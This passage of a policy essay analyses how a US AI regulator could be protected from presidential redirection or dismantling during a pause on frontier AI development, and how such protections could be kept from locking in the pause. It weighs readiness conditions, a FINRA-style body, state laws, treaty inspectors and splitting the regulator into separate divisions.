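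This would give AI companies a reason to want a capable regulator. A president who dismissed the inspectors would prolong the pause, and companies that had supported that president would complain. None of the other eight options would lead the pause's opponents to defend the agency.

But Congress could remove the condition with an ordinary law. A hostile director could also declare an inadequate regulator ready, so someone else would need to make that decision. The Government Accountability Office could publish an assessment without making the final decision. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to the official who leads the office, because Congress can remove that official.

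Supporters of the pause could abuse the condition too. If development can't resume until the regulator is ready, a government that wants a permanent pause can get one by keeping the regulator short of staff. A deadline would limit this, perhaps by requiring Congress to vote if the regulator wasn't ready after three years. The condition also stops protecting the regulator once development resumes. To keep companies interested in a working regulator after that, Congress would have to require the regulator's approval for each major new model.

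### Preventing redirection

Rules inside a single agency give little protection against a leader who wants the agency to do something else. A second body can help by continuing the work, or at least by showing that the first has stopped.

The staff of a body modeled on FINRA would not be federal employees, so a president could not dismiss them during probation or lay them off. The body could also pay more than the government does. But the president could still influence it through the SEC, whose members have probably had no protection from removal since *Slaughter*.

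The companies that paid for such a body would also have influence over it. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies taking money from the issuers they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that companies help pay for shared testing equipment, but that the work of deciding what counts as safe be funded only from outside the industry. This division would be especially important during a pause, when every member of the body might profit from a lower standard.

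The law also limits what a private regulator can do by itself. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could halt a company's research would face a stronger form of the same objection, so it would probably need a government agency to approve its most serious orders, and a hostile agency could block them.

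State regulators are the best backup, because a president can't dismiss them. California already makes developers of the largest models publish their plans for managing risks and report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. But states have fewer specialists than the federal government and no access to its classified information. They can also repeal their laws, as Colorado did in May 2026 when it replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one.

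The main threat to this option comes from Congress. The Great American AI Act draft would override state rules on the development of AI models, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, though state attorneys general could still receive every audit report. The Senate draft would also override state laws, while the SAFE AI Act outline would let states go further than the federal rules. If Congress replaces state laws with a single federal regulator, a hostile president has only one agency to disable, though companies have a fair complaint about having to follow many different laws.

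Treaty duties would involve foreign governments. If the treaty created an international body with its own inspectors, a president could refuse to let them in but could not fire them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of a technical body staffed by representatives of the member countries, but the American representatives could still be on probation in their US government jobs.

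Other countries would notice quickly if the United States stopped inspecting its companies, and they could respond with sanctions or resume their own development. Some proposals would also refer violations to the United Nations Security Council, which would achieve little against a country with a veto. A president might leave the treaty, as George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. That would at least be a public decision with visible consequences, whereas a president can redirect a domestic agency with a private instruction.

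### Protecting the regulator without locking in the pause

Some of these protections could also be used to keep a pause going after voters have turned against it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals are meant to be temporary, because broad restrictions block the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. If a president and Congress win an election on a promise to end the pause, they should be able to end it, and not all the inspectors who enforced it should expect to keep their jobs.

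The case for protection is much stronger for the people who test models. A government can favor rapid AI development and still need to know whether a new system can break into power grids or help someone make a weapon. If it dismissed its testers and later changed its mind, replacing them might take years, and companies could release dangerous models in the meantime.

However, the new government might reasonably distrust the testers. An agency created to enforce a pause will tend to attract people who believe in the pause, and they may be slow to find any model safe. It would help if the agency published its methods, recruited from several backgrounds, and let outside auditors repeat its tests.

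Congress could also split the regulator into two divisions from the start. One would inspect data centers and track chips, under legal duties that ended with the pause. The other would evaluate models, with a separate budget and legal duties that continued when development resumed. Congress could then close the first division without affecting the second. If an election fell at the end of year two, the earliest hires would have had the most time to finish probation, so they should go to the evaluation division.
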